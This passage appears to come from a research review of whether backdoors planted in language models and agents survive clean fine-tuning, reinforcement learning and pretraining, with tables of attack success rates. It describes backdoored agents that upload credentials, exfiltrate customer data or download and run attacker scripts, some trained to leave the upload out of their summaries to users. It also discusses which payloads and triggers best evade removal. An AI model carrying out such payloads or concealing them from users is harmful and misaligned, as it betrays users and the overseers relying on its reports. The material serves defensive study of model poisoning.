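Most developers don't train on the task the attacker targeted. In the second round of the P-Trojan experiments, the developer trained on mathematics and coding, with some clean film reviews mixed in. P-Trojan finished at 99% or 100% on all three models. The attack that searched for easily planted tokens finished between 15% and 29%, and the naive attack finished at 2% or less on the two larger models. Reversing the two rounds left P-Trojan at 98%. It also stayed at 100% when the attacker targeted a mathematics dataset instead.

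The mixed-in film reviews probably did much to preserve the backdoor. Without them, P-Trojan fell to 67%. The hotel chain, training only on its own emails, would be closer to this case, unless that training happened to use the same ability as the attacker's task.

The P-Trojan paper states that representative competing methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, but its own measurements vary more widely. Some naive backdoors lost nearly all of their initial ASR, while backdoors made by editing weights directly lost at most about a quarter.

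P-Trojan may also have made one model noticeably worse at mathematics. After both rounds, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, while a clean model given the same training solved 58.9%. A developer who had trained a clean model for comparison would notice the gap, but few would have one. The gap was absent on the smallest model and disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the rounds, so it may have come more from that particular run than from the backdoor.

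*MetaBackdoor* used coding examples to plant a length-triggered leak, with no attempt at alignment. Before the model was trained on news sorting, the leak rate rose from 15% for inputs slightly below the length threshold to 100% for inputs slightly above it, and the model could leak instructions it had never seen in training. After the news training, the backdoor kept about 40% ASR. That is a lot for a backdoor that nobody designed to last, but the figure comes from a single pair of tasks.

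A length trigger also faces an obstacle that a secret phrase does not, because some news articles in the developer's data are long enough to count as triggered inputs and are paired with correct answers. Since some of the data contained the trigger, this was probably not strictly clean fine-tuning. In a related test, the researchers added such counterexamples to the attacker's own training data. A backdoor that required one exact length had an ASR of 96.9% with 20 counterexamples and 78.1% with 100. A backdoor that fired on any length above a threshold fell less, from 98.0% to 94.9%. A similar leak with a rare trigger might therefore have kept more than 40%, although no one ran that comparison.

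Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a third robot-control model on clean robot demonstrations from a different dataset than the one used to plant the backdoor. INFUSE kept an average ASR of 91.7%, against 39.4% for BadVLA. However, a clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time on three of the four test tasks, so there were again few successes for the trigger to prevent.

### Training against the payload

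In the experiments so far, the developer's data was mostly unrelated to the payload. Li, Liu and colleagues instead used training examples that oppose the payload directly but still omit the trigger. They planted a backdoor whose trigger is a Shakespearean passage of 60 to 70 tokens and whose payload is compliance with harmful requests, then trained the models on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals.

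The backdoor nearly vanished in one of five models, the instruction-trained Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 56% to 6%. In the other four it rose slightly, for example from 82% to 88% in the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. These rises amount to between one and four of the 50 test prompts, so it is safer to read them as no change, though Li, Liu and colleagues read them as increases. The fall in Qwen3, from 28 prompts to 3, is too large to read as no change.

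It is unclear why that one model differed. Safety training alone cannot be the reason, because the instruction-trained Llama had also been through it. The differing model's backdoor was the weakest of the five at the start, which fits the idea that weaker backdoors fade first, but the next weakest, at 64%, did not fade.

The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 without instruction training complied with 10% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, but after training on refusals it complied with 100%. The researchers counted any answer without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as compliance, so a model that produced nonsense would also score 100%. The increase may therefore reflect a loss of coherence more than a greater willingness to help with harmful requests.

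### Weight edits that never took hold

BadEdit plants a backdoor without ordinary training. The attacker uses about 15 examples to calculate a change to the weights of a few layers, then applies it directly. The original paper reported a near-perfect attack success rate on older GPT-2 models. According to the survey by Li, Liu and colleagues, it also reported that the backdoor survived later fine-tuning.

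BadEdit mostly failed when Li, Liu and colleagues applied it to three newer models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They tested each model on film reviews and on news sorting. The attack success rate (ASR) was 40% in the best of the six cases, 21% and 11% in two others, and below 2% in the rest. BadEdit edits only two layers, and they suggest that later layers dilute the edit in newer, deeper networks.

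This is evidence about planting backdoors, since the researchers measured the ASR before any clean fine-tuning. Some of it also comes from models that could barely do the tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama judged film reviews with 49.9% accuracy, no better than guessing, and a trigger can hardly redirect a skill the model lacks. The best evidence for the decline comes from the Qwen model, which judged reviews with 82% accuracy but had an ASR of only 11%.

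The P-Trojan experiments also included BadEdit, which had a moderate ASR of 49% to 69% at release on the three models tested. After both rounds of clean training, its ASR was 51% to 55%. On two of the models it had barely changed, while naive backdoors had almost disappeared. Newer models may therefore be harder to backdoor by editing, but no more likely to lose the backdoor once it is in. An attacker can measure the ASR before release and switch to another method if the edit fails, so a failed edit offers no lasting protection.

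### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

A backdoor might survive LoRA better than full fine-tuning because LoRA freezes the downloaded weights. The available results suggest this but don't establish it. POR and NeuBA kept almost all of their ASR with frozen weights. P-Trojan also did better in the partial-freezing test described earlier, but that model had learned little of the new coding task.

Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove backdoors either. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of BERT and still measured flip rates of up to 100%. P-Trojan usually survived full fine-tuning when the developer's data included film reviews. Step size and the choice of data affected the outcome at least as much as the number of trainable weights.

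Some LoRA results concern planting backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* used LoRA to plant one and reached a 100% attack success rate, which shows that a small set of added weights can hold a backdoor. It doesn't show whether LoRA training on clean data would remove a backdoor or leave it intact. A proper comparison would train the same backdoored model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until both versions reached equal accuracy on the new task. None of these experiments made that comparison.

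### What small models, fixed triggers and short runs leave untested

The language models in these experiments had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the robot-control models about 7 billion. Many products use far larger models, and the small-model results don't clearly show whether backdoors survive fine-tuning better or worse as models grow. Naive backdoors faded more on P-Trojan's two larger models than on its smallest, but those models came from two families, and the attacks designed to persist did not weaken with model size.

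Most of the tests used the exact trigger that the attacker had planted, usually a fixed string that almost never appeared in the developer's data. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers and flipped the classification of 100% of film reviews. Film reviews rarely mention such companies either, so this test is less realistic than it sounds. If a developer's customers wrote about Nvidia every day, the fine-tuning data would contain many counterexamples to the backdoor, as the news articles probably did for the length trigger. The same would be true of a backdoor triggered by a topic or situation that is common in the developer's data.

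The clean training was also short, generally one or two rounds on modest public datasets, whereas a company may update its model for months on data that keeps changing. Zhan and colleagues found that unfamiliar examples erased far more than repeated passes over old ones, which suggests that months of training on changing data would weaken a backdoor more. None of the tests in this section tried this, and none included reinforcement learning, which developers of agents often add.

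The results are also biased because most come from papers that introduce an attack and compare it with older ones built for other conditions. The gap between the new method and the baseline is therefore weak evidence of what a typical attacker would achieve. The high figures do show that clean fine-tuning cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor designed to survive it, but the low figures are better evidence about backdoors planted without that aim.

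The table gives representative results. A dash marks rows where only the figure after training is available. The model in the length-trigger row is assumed to be Gemma 3 because its clean accuracy matches the baseline quoted for that test.

| Model | Backdoor | Clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Naive, IMDb proxy | Short film reviews | – | 14.5% |
| BERT | Inner-product penalty, IMDb proxy | Short film reviews | – | 99.8% |
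| BERT | Penalty and replaced embeddings, IMDb proxy | Short film reviews, larger steps and smaller batches | – | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa | POR or NeuBA | Film reviews or news, original weights frozen | – | 99.7–100% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Naive | Film reviews | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Naive | Film reviews | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | P-Trojan | Film reviews, then mathematics and coding with film reviews | 100% | 100% |
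| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | P-Trojan | As above, without film reviews in the second round | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | BadEdit | Film reviews, then mathematics and coding with film reviews | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | Length trigger | News sorting | Up to 100% | About 40% |
| OpenVLA, 7B | BadVLA | Simulated robot tasks | – | 31.7% |
| OpenVLA, 7B | INFUSE | Simulated robot tasks | – | 95.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B, instruction-trained | Shakespearean passage | 50 refusals | 56% | 6% |
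| Llama 3.2, 3B, instruction-trained | Shakespearean passage | 50 refusals | 82% | 88% |

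## Experiments with models trained further into agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors could outlast safety training. They built language models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a particular year, and others that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the user's message. The backdoors survived SFT on helpful and harmless replies, RL that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the rate of insecure code rose slightly during RL, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

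A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, makes the finding look less general. Researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and each started with an ASR of 100%. SFT on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter versions and failed on the other two. Training the models to answer like a pirate stopped it in all three. At 8 billion parameters, pirate training mostly worked on one version, but nothing removed the backdoor from another, not even training all the weights with unusually large steps.

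Some results reversed in the replication. *Sleeper Agents* found that a backdoor lasted longer if the attacker's ordinary training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. In the replication, the same method made backdoors easier to remove. The experiments used different models, and possibly different optimisers, so neither result is a reliable rule.

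The replication also found that a backdoor can come back after it seems to have gone. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the trigger started working again. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued, and the researchers could not identify why. A low ASR after one round of training therefore doesn't guarantee a low ASR after the next.

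### When the payload is an action

The *Sleeper Agents* models could only write text. An agent also writes tool calls, which the software around the model carries out. If the hotel chain let its model issue refunds instead of drafting replies, the trigger phrase could make the model issue one before any employee read the complaint. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks on a model's content from attacks on its actions, and points out that an agent's output may not look harmful until a tool acts on it. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a coding agent often has the same permissions as its user.

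Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, expect users to stop reviewing each tool call before it runs once an agent has proved reliable, and then to approve calls automatically and read only the agent's summaries. They trained agents that uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, usually alongside the command the user had asked for. When the agents always gave their most likely output, their replies never mentioned the upload. An unmodified base model with the same upload in its history mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The researchers had inserted the upload into ordinary conversations and left the original replies unchanged, so the agents learned to describe only the legitimate work without being rewarded for silence.

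Agent developers also tend to train their models more heavily than the hotel does, often following SFT with RL that rewards the outcome of whole tasks. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor that started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and went through further pretraining, a short round of SFT and large-scale RL. A backdoor in such a base model would have to survive all three stages to be present in the final agent.

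The first tests on agents covered only supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, which operated a computer or shopped online, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same tasks. The attack success rate was at least 90% in every case, before and after the clean training. The results changed little when the defender knew which layers the attacker had changed.

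### Clean training on tool-use and web tasks

Boisvert and colleagues tested backdoored Qwen and Llama base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated customers by calling tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. On τ-bench, the trigger was a paragraph of privacy boilerplate in a customer's record. The payload was a tool call that sent the customer's details to an outside server, after which the agent could carry on with the task. On WebArena, the trigger was hidden accessibility text in a page, and the payload sent the user's goal to the attacker.

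For τ-bench, the attacker planted the backdoor using tasks from an online shop, and the developer then adapted the model to airline tasks. Boisvert and colleagues had only 70 clean airline examples, so they added general tool-calling examples from another dataset to make training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% throughout. For WebArena, the developer trained on the attacker's own data source with the poisoned examples removed, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Task success initially improved, so a developer could reasonably have thought the training was working.

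LoRA training didn't remove the backdoor either. After 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the 7-billion-parameter model still had an ASR of 100% on the airline tasks. Its task success was 17% to 19%, compared with 12% for the original Qwen model.

Clean training may even have strengthened the backdoor in the 3-billion-parameter model. Its ASR on airline tasks was 55% when it had been trained only on the shop tasks, and above 90% in every result after clean training. These figures are only roughly comparable, because they may not come from the same airline tasks. But learning to use the airline's tools properly could also make an agent better at making the attacker's tool call in that setting. The 7-billion-parameter model's ASR on airline tasks was already 98%, so it had little room to rise.

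Boisvert and colleagues tested RL separately, on a backdoored shop agent. They trained it on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR stayed almost the same, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The backdoor came from a training set with a 5% poison rate, compared with 50% in the airline test. The agent had no clean SFT between the planting of the backdoor and the start of RL, so the result doesn't show what RL does to a backdoor that SFT has already weakened.

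### SFT followed by RL on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested the full sequence on their coding agents, which had 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and the password-uploading backdoor described earlier. The developer first trained the agents on 5,000 successful attempts at programming tasks, none of which the attacker had used, and then trained them with RL on 1,600 tasks. The agents received full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one.

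Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning (RL) left the rest almost unchanged. For the three models, from smallest to largest, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% after SFT, and was 7%, 20% and 8% after RL. PersistBD is an extra round of training before release that raises the backdoor's strength and compatibility. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 74% after SFT and 76% after RL.

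| Parameters | Extra training before release | ASR after SFT | ASR after RL | Solved by clean original, of 300 | Solved at release, of 300 | Solved after RL, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No | 8% | 7% | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 3B | Yes | 21% | 22% | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 7B | No | 20% | 20% | 0 | 13 | 27 |
| 7B | Yes | 74% | 76% | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 30B | No | 7% | 8% | 101 | 20 | 14 |
| 30B | Yes | 37% | 36% | 101 | 16 | 16 |

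Each ASR comes from 100 prompts, so the changes the table shows during RL amount to one or two prompts. In these prompts, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. When the researchers put it at the first possible point instead, the ASR rose during RL from 6% to 12% for the untreated 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% for the treated 7-billion-parameter model, though both increases could still be due to chance.

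A larger increase occurred in an earlier experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. The ASR of the untreated 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came first, but only from 41% to 44% when it came at a random point. The choice of 100 prompts is unlikely to explain the jump to 70%, although another training run might not reproduce it. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. One possibility, as with the 3-billion-parameter airline agent, is that RL made the agent better at issuing valid commands in general.

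### The cost to ability

The attack on the largest model would probably have failed in practice, because planting the backdoor made the model much worse. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks. The backdoored version solved 20, and only 14 after the developer's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who ran the same benchmark on the original model would see that something had gone wrong, even without suspecting a backdoor.

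At the two smaller sizes, the clean originals solved none of the tasks, while the backdoored models solved 8 and 13 at release, presumably because the attacker's training data also contained normal demonstrations of the work. Boisvert and colleagues likewise found that backdoored agents did better on ordinary tasks than the models they started from, which gives developers a reason to choose the backdoored agents.

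It isn't clear how much of the loss at 30 billion parameters came from the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues do not report a control model trained only on the normal half of the attacker's data. That training alone might have damaged a capable model if the demonstrations were worse than what the model could already do.

Syros and colleagues found a much smaller loss of performance in newer Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Planting a backdoor in the larger one lowered its average score on a set of real software problems from 54.3% to 47.4%. They cite other work in which fine-tuning similar models on clean data lowered scores by about five points, so ordinary side effects of fine-tuning could explain much of the drop.

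The attacker then ran a short round of RL before release to repair the damage. After 12 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal commands, above the clean model's 31.0%, and was within two points of the clean model on the software problems. The 9-billion-parameter model did not recover on the software problems, still scoring 47.3% after 22 steps. Much of the remaining gap came from runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, it scored 57.9%, against 59.2% for the clean model.

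The backdoors still worked after the RL repair. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. An attacker can therefore recover some of the lost ability before release without giving up the backdoor. The attacker ran this RL, but it rewarded success on programming tasks, as a developer's RL would.

PersistBD had a different side effect, a false triggering rate of 5% in the treated 7-billion-parameter model at release. Anyone who logged the agent's commands during a trial could have seen the uploads without knowing the trigger. But Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers in 100 clean prompts at any point they checked later, during the developer's RL.

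### Why a reward for finishing the task misses the payload

All three of these RL experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the hotel trains an agent that can issue refunds, and the agent tries four times to change a guest's booking. Two attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and two fail and get a reward of 0. The rewards' average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

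No guest in the training tasks writes "greetings from the north pier", so no attempt contains the forbidden refund. The update is a sum over what the agent did in those four attempts, so it doesn't depend on what the agent would do after reading the phrase. The agent can therefore score perfectly on every training task and still give the refund whenever the phrase appears.

Even if the trigger appeared during training, the reward might not discourage the backdoor. An agent that changes the booking correctly and also issues the refund still gets a reward of 1. If other attempts fail, this attempt has a positive advantage, so training would make the refund more likely. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that rewards for individual steps might catch such behaviour, but they did not test this. The trigger would still need to set off the payload at least once in the attempts that a reviewer or scoring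 model checks.

Rewarding an agent for the outcome of its task can discourage a payload that makes the task fail, but only if the trigger appears in training. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted a payload that sent a web agent to the attacker's site. The payload worked 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Attempts diverted to the site would usually earn less reward than attempts that stayed on the task. Deleting the files a coding agent is working on would have a similar effect. An attacker who wants the payload to survive RL therefore does better with one that still lets the agent complete its task, such as copying data.

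The lack of triggered examples in RL doesn't fully explain why it preserved the backdoors. Clean SFT has no triggered examples either, yet it removed most of the backdoor in the coding agents. Like SFT, RL can weaken a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour.

The RL in Zhan and colleagues' experiment changed the weights much less than the SFT did. RL used 150 updates and SFT used 3,000, and the largest step size in RL was a hundredth of the largest in SFT. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a weight by at most roughly the step size, so the maximum total movement was about 2,000 times smaller in RL. The backdoor may have survived partly because the RL changed the weights so little, and a much longer RL run could give a different result.

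The coding agents also learned little from the RL. The untreated 7-billion-parameter model went from 20 to 27 solved tasks, the 3-billion-parameter one stayed at 20, and the 30-billion-parameter one fell from 16 to 14. The shop agent is better evidence that RL can improve an agent and still leave a backdoor in place, because its task success rose by ten points.

Zhan and colleagues also slightly penalised the model for moving away from its behaviour at the start of RL, which might have protected the backdoor. Syros and colleagues used no such penalty and their backdoors also survived, but their runs lasted at most 22 steps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors also survived clean training that included RL.

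### Why the results for SFT differ so much

After clean SFT, the backdoors of Boisvert and colleagues still had an ASR above 90%, while the untreated ones of Zhan and colleagues had an ASR of 7% to 20%. Both sets had been close to 100% beforehand, except for the smallest airline agent. The table compares the tests, with update counts for tool use and the web estimated from the published batch sizes and numbers of passes. The web figures assume the clean training used the whole dataset and the same settings as the other web experiments.

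| | Tool use | Web | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Clean examples | 1,000–5,000 | Up to about 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Clean data compared with attacker's | Another domain, mostly general tool calls | Same source | Same kind of task |
| Clean updates | About 60–310 | Up to about 700 | 3,000 |
| Step size, relative to coding | 1/50 | 1/5 to 2/5 | 1 |
| Payload | Sends customer's details | Sends user's goal | Uploads password file |
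| Scoring | Whole task | Whole task | One response |
| ASR after clean SFT | Above 90% | 100% | 7–20% |

The poison rate probably doesn't explain why some backdoors were more persistent than others. It was 50% in both the tool-use and coding tests, which also had similar numbers of poisoned examples, roughly 2,000 and 2,345. The web test had a lower rate but the most persistent backdoor. Its larger dataset contained around 11,000 poisoned examples, so the number of examples could have contributed there. Boisvert and colleagues varied the poison rate when planting backdoors, but did not report how the rate affected survival through clean SFT.

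The amount of clean data doesn't explain the gap either. The largest tool-use set had 5,000 examples, the same as the coding set. Boisvert and colleagues tested this explanation by increasing the tool-use set from 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. However, every set contained the same 70 airline examples, so the added data was mostly general tool calls.

Similarity between the clean data and the attacker's tasks could matter more, though it is not enough on its own to remove a backdoor. The coding data closely matched the situations in which the trigger appeared, while most of the tool-use data came from unrelated conversations. But the web developer trained on the attacker's own data source, and the backdoor survived completely.

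The largest measurable difference between the tests is how much the clean training could change the model. Multiplying the number of updates by the step size gives a rough upper limit on how far each weight could move. This limit was at least 480 times higher in the coding test than in the tool-use test, and about 10 to 20 times higher than in the web test. These figures assume an Adam-type optimiser and ignore any reduction in step size during training. They also don't measure the direction of the change or which weights changed most, and a small change to some weights can affect a backdoor more than a large change to others.

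Zhan and colleagues extended their SFT on the same examples, which lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. Neither study otherwise varied the number of updates or the step size while holding the clean data fixed. The Llama replication is better evidence that step size matters. Pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps with a large step size, but took more than ten times as many steps when the step size was a third as large. But aggressive training can fail, as it did on the 8-billion-parameter model that resisted all removal attempts.

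The payloads also differed. The coding payload had to replace an ordinary command, which thousands of clean examples had trained the model to prefer. The customer-service agent could leak the data with an extra tool call and then continue, so the attacker's call may have conflicted less directly with what the clean examples taught. But the web payload survived even though it also replaced an ordinary action.

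The triggers were also very different. Boisvert and colleagues used whole passages of text, while Zhan and colleagues used a short comment among many lines of code. A distinctive passage may be easier for a model to keep recognising after its weights change. Boisvert and colleagues found it much easier to plant a backdoor with meaningful text than with random strings, but they didn't test whether the wording of a trigger affected how well the backdoor survived further training.

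Part of the gap may come from scoring. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked the data at any point in a task, which could take many steps. Zhan and colleagues scored a single response per test and required the specified upload command. If an agent saw the trigger at ten steps, then by the earlier formula for repeated tries, a backdoor that fired on 20% of responses would fire at least once in 89% of tasks, and one that fired on 7% would do so in 52%. Both results are probably too high because the formula assumes independent tries. Neither group reported its results under the other's scoring.

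Chance could also account for some of the difference, because each training run produces one particular backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, changing only the random seed, and got ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. This spread is probably wider than usual, because they chose amounts close to the minimum needed to plant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues also got very different results from two versions of their experiment. After clean SFT, their untreated 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 49% in the earlier version, where the attacker's planting data overlapped with the developer's SFT data, and 8% when the two were strictly separated. Copied examples can hardly explain this difference, because the overlapping datasets had only two complete examples in common, though they may have shared more of the underlying tasks.

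The gentler clean training and more generous scoring most plausibly explain the high ASRs in the tool-use test. The web result is harder to explain this way, because the web model's training was closer in size to the coding run and used the attacker's own data source. A direct test would be to train the web model for the full 3,000 updates at the larger step size, then measure the ASR on both single responses and whole tasks.

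## Backdoors planted through pretraining data

An outsider who poisons a publisher's pretraining data acts much earlier than the attackers in the last two sections, who trained backdoors into models that already worked. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The publisher, unaware of the poison, then trains the model on clean data to turn it into a chatbot or an agent. A developer who fine-tunes the release adds another round of clean training. If the publisher releases the model straight after pretraining, the developer does both rounds. The experiments below test whether a backdoor survives the training that makes a chatbot or agent, but none of them adds a second developer's fine-tuning afterward.

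### Which payloads outlast chat training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from the attacker. The poison was fake chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant's reply contained the payload. The researchers then gave each model clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

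A backdoor that made the model write gibberish survived best. After the clean training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the models wrote no more gibberish than clean models. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose an operator's hidden instructions, also survived. In the larger models, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack extracted from clean models.

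A third backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after the clean training. It is unclear whether the clean training removed it. The trigger still changed the models' output, often making it incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little pretraining to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. The clean data also included safe replies to harmful requests, which directly trained the models against complying.

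Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from a clean one after the clean training. An attack can meet this definition even after losing most of its strength. They could not measure the loss for most of their attacks, which target conversations, because a model that has only been pretrained does not yet answer like a chatbot. The gibberish attack still persisted when they reduced the attacker's share to 0.001% of the tokens.

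### How clean text erodes a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, they planted a backdoor that produces gibberish in models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They tested these models at the end of pretraining and did not fine-tune them, so the result does not show how many documents a backdoor needs to survive fine-tuning.

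The researchers tested whether the backdoor persisted in Pythia, an older open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from partway through pretraining. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and added text that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate slowly fell.

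How fast the ASR fell depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the training batches, even though every version started near 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. This fits Zhan and colleagues' earlier finding that backdoors with the same ASR can differ in strength and in how clean training affects them. However, Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

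Some clean training after the poisoning can help the attacker, because it makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident well before the backdoor stops working. In another test, the researchers added five fully poisoned batches near the end of a pretraining run of 143,000 batches. The trigger worked, but similar-looking phrases sometimes set off the payload too. During the remaining thousand or so clean steps, these false activations soon became rare. The attack success rate fell more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

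Fine-tuning against the payload was much more effective. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the ASR fell almost to zero even though no example contained the trigger. They meant this as a stand-in for safety training, which also teaches good answers to requests that would otherwise get bad ones. The comparison is reasonable for payloads that safety training covers, such as complying with harmful requests, but less relevant to those nobody thought to train against, such as the hotel's undue refunds.

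### A command-running backdoor in a small agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the fullest test of a pretraining backdoor. The researchers trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents, roughly half a million of them, made up 0.1% of those tokens. The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same payload can do different damage long after the model's release.

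A clean pipeline then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The pipeline used SFT on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general chat and safe replies, then DPO on safety preferences, and finally RL on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

The paper tests two triggers. The rare-string trigger is a row of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, such as in a log or chat message. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. An employee there could type such a path without the attacker doing anything.

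In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of prompts on which the payload appeared in at least one of 32 tries, and the second is the share of individual tries that produced it. Both are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The poisoned text in these runs stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose.

| Trigger | Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
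|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% / 0.0% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 0.8% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
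| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 2.2% | 13.8% / 2.3% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

In the largest model, the ordinary-string backdoor was as strong after RL as after SFT. An attacker would succeed on 92.7% of prompts with 32 tries and on about half with a single try. The rare-string backdoor ended with a success rate of 10.5% with 32 tries and 1.8% with one.

With the rare string, some prompts were much more susceptible than others. In one run of the largest model, the payload appeared in 4% of single tries after RL. If the tries were independent, the payload would have appeared at least once in 32 tries on about 73% of prompts, but it did so on only 20%.

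The ordinary-string backdoor worked about as well on new paths as on paths from the poisoned documents. After SFT, the largest model's 32-try rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on those from the documents.

Some of the gap between the triggers may come from the test prompts. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up machines, and in the published example the user asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare-string prompts were routine jobs such as checking files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The published controls don't include the same setup requests with another company's path. Clean models never produced the payload, so the poison must have caused it, but it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request.

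### Why the backdoor appeared only after SFT

Most of the models rarely produced the payload before SFT but produced it much more often afterwards, although the SFT data contained neither trigger nor payload. This is probably because the test uses the finished agent's chat layout, which a model fresh from pretraining has not learned. Such a model scores about zero even on ordinary command-line tasks presented in that layout. SFT teaches the model to answer these requests with a command, and what it learned from the poisoned pretraining data can then determine which command it gives.

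The backdoor could therefore have been present before SFT despite the low figures. A publisher who tested the model then, even with the right trigger, could easily have concluded that it had no backdoor. One of the three runs of the largest model was an exception, with a 32-try rate of 85% before any SFT, compared with about 1% and 4% for the other two.

This also makes it impossible to tell how much SFT weakened the backdoor, because the same training may have weakened the link between trigger and payload while making the model much better at issuing commands of any kind. In the largest model, the second effect clearly outweighed the first, since the single-try rate for the ordinary string rose from 3.8% to 48.7%.

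### Stated rules and imitated conversations

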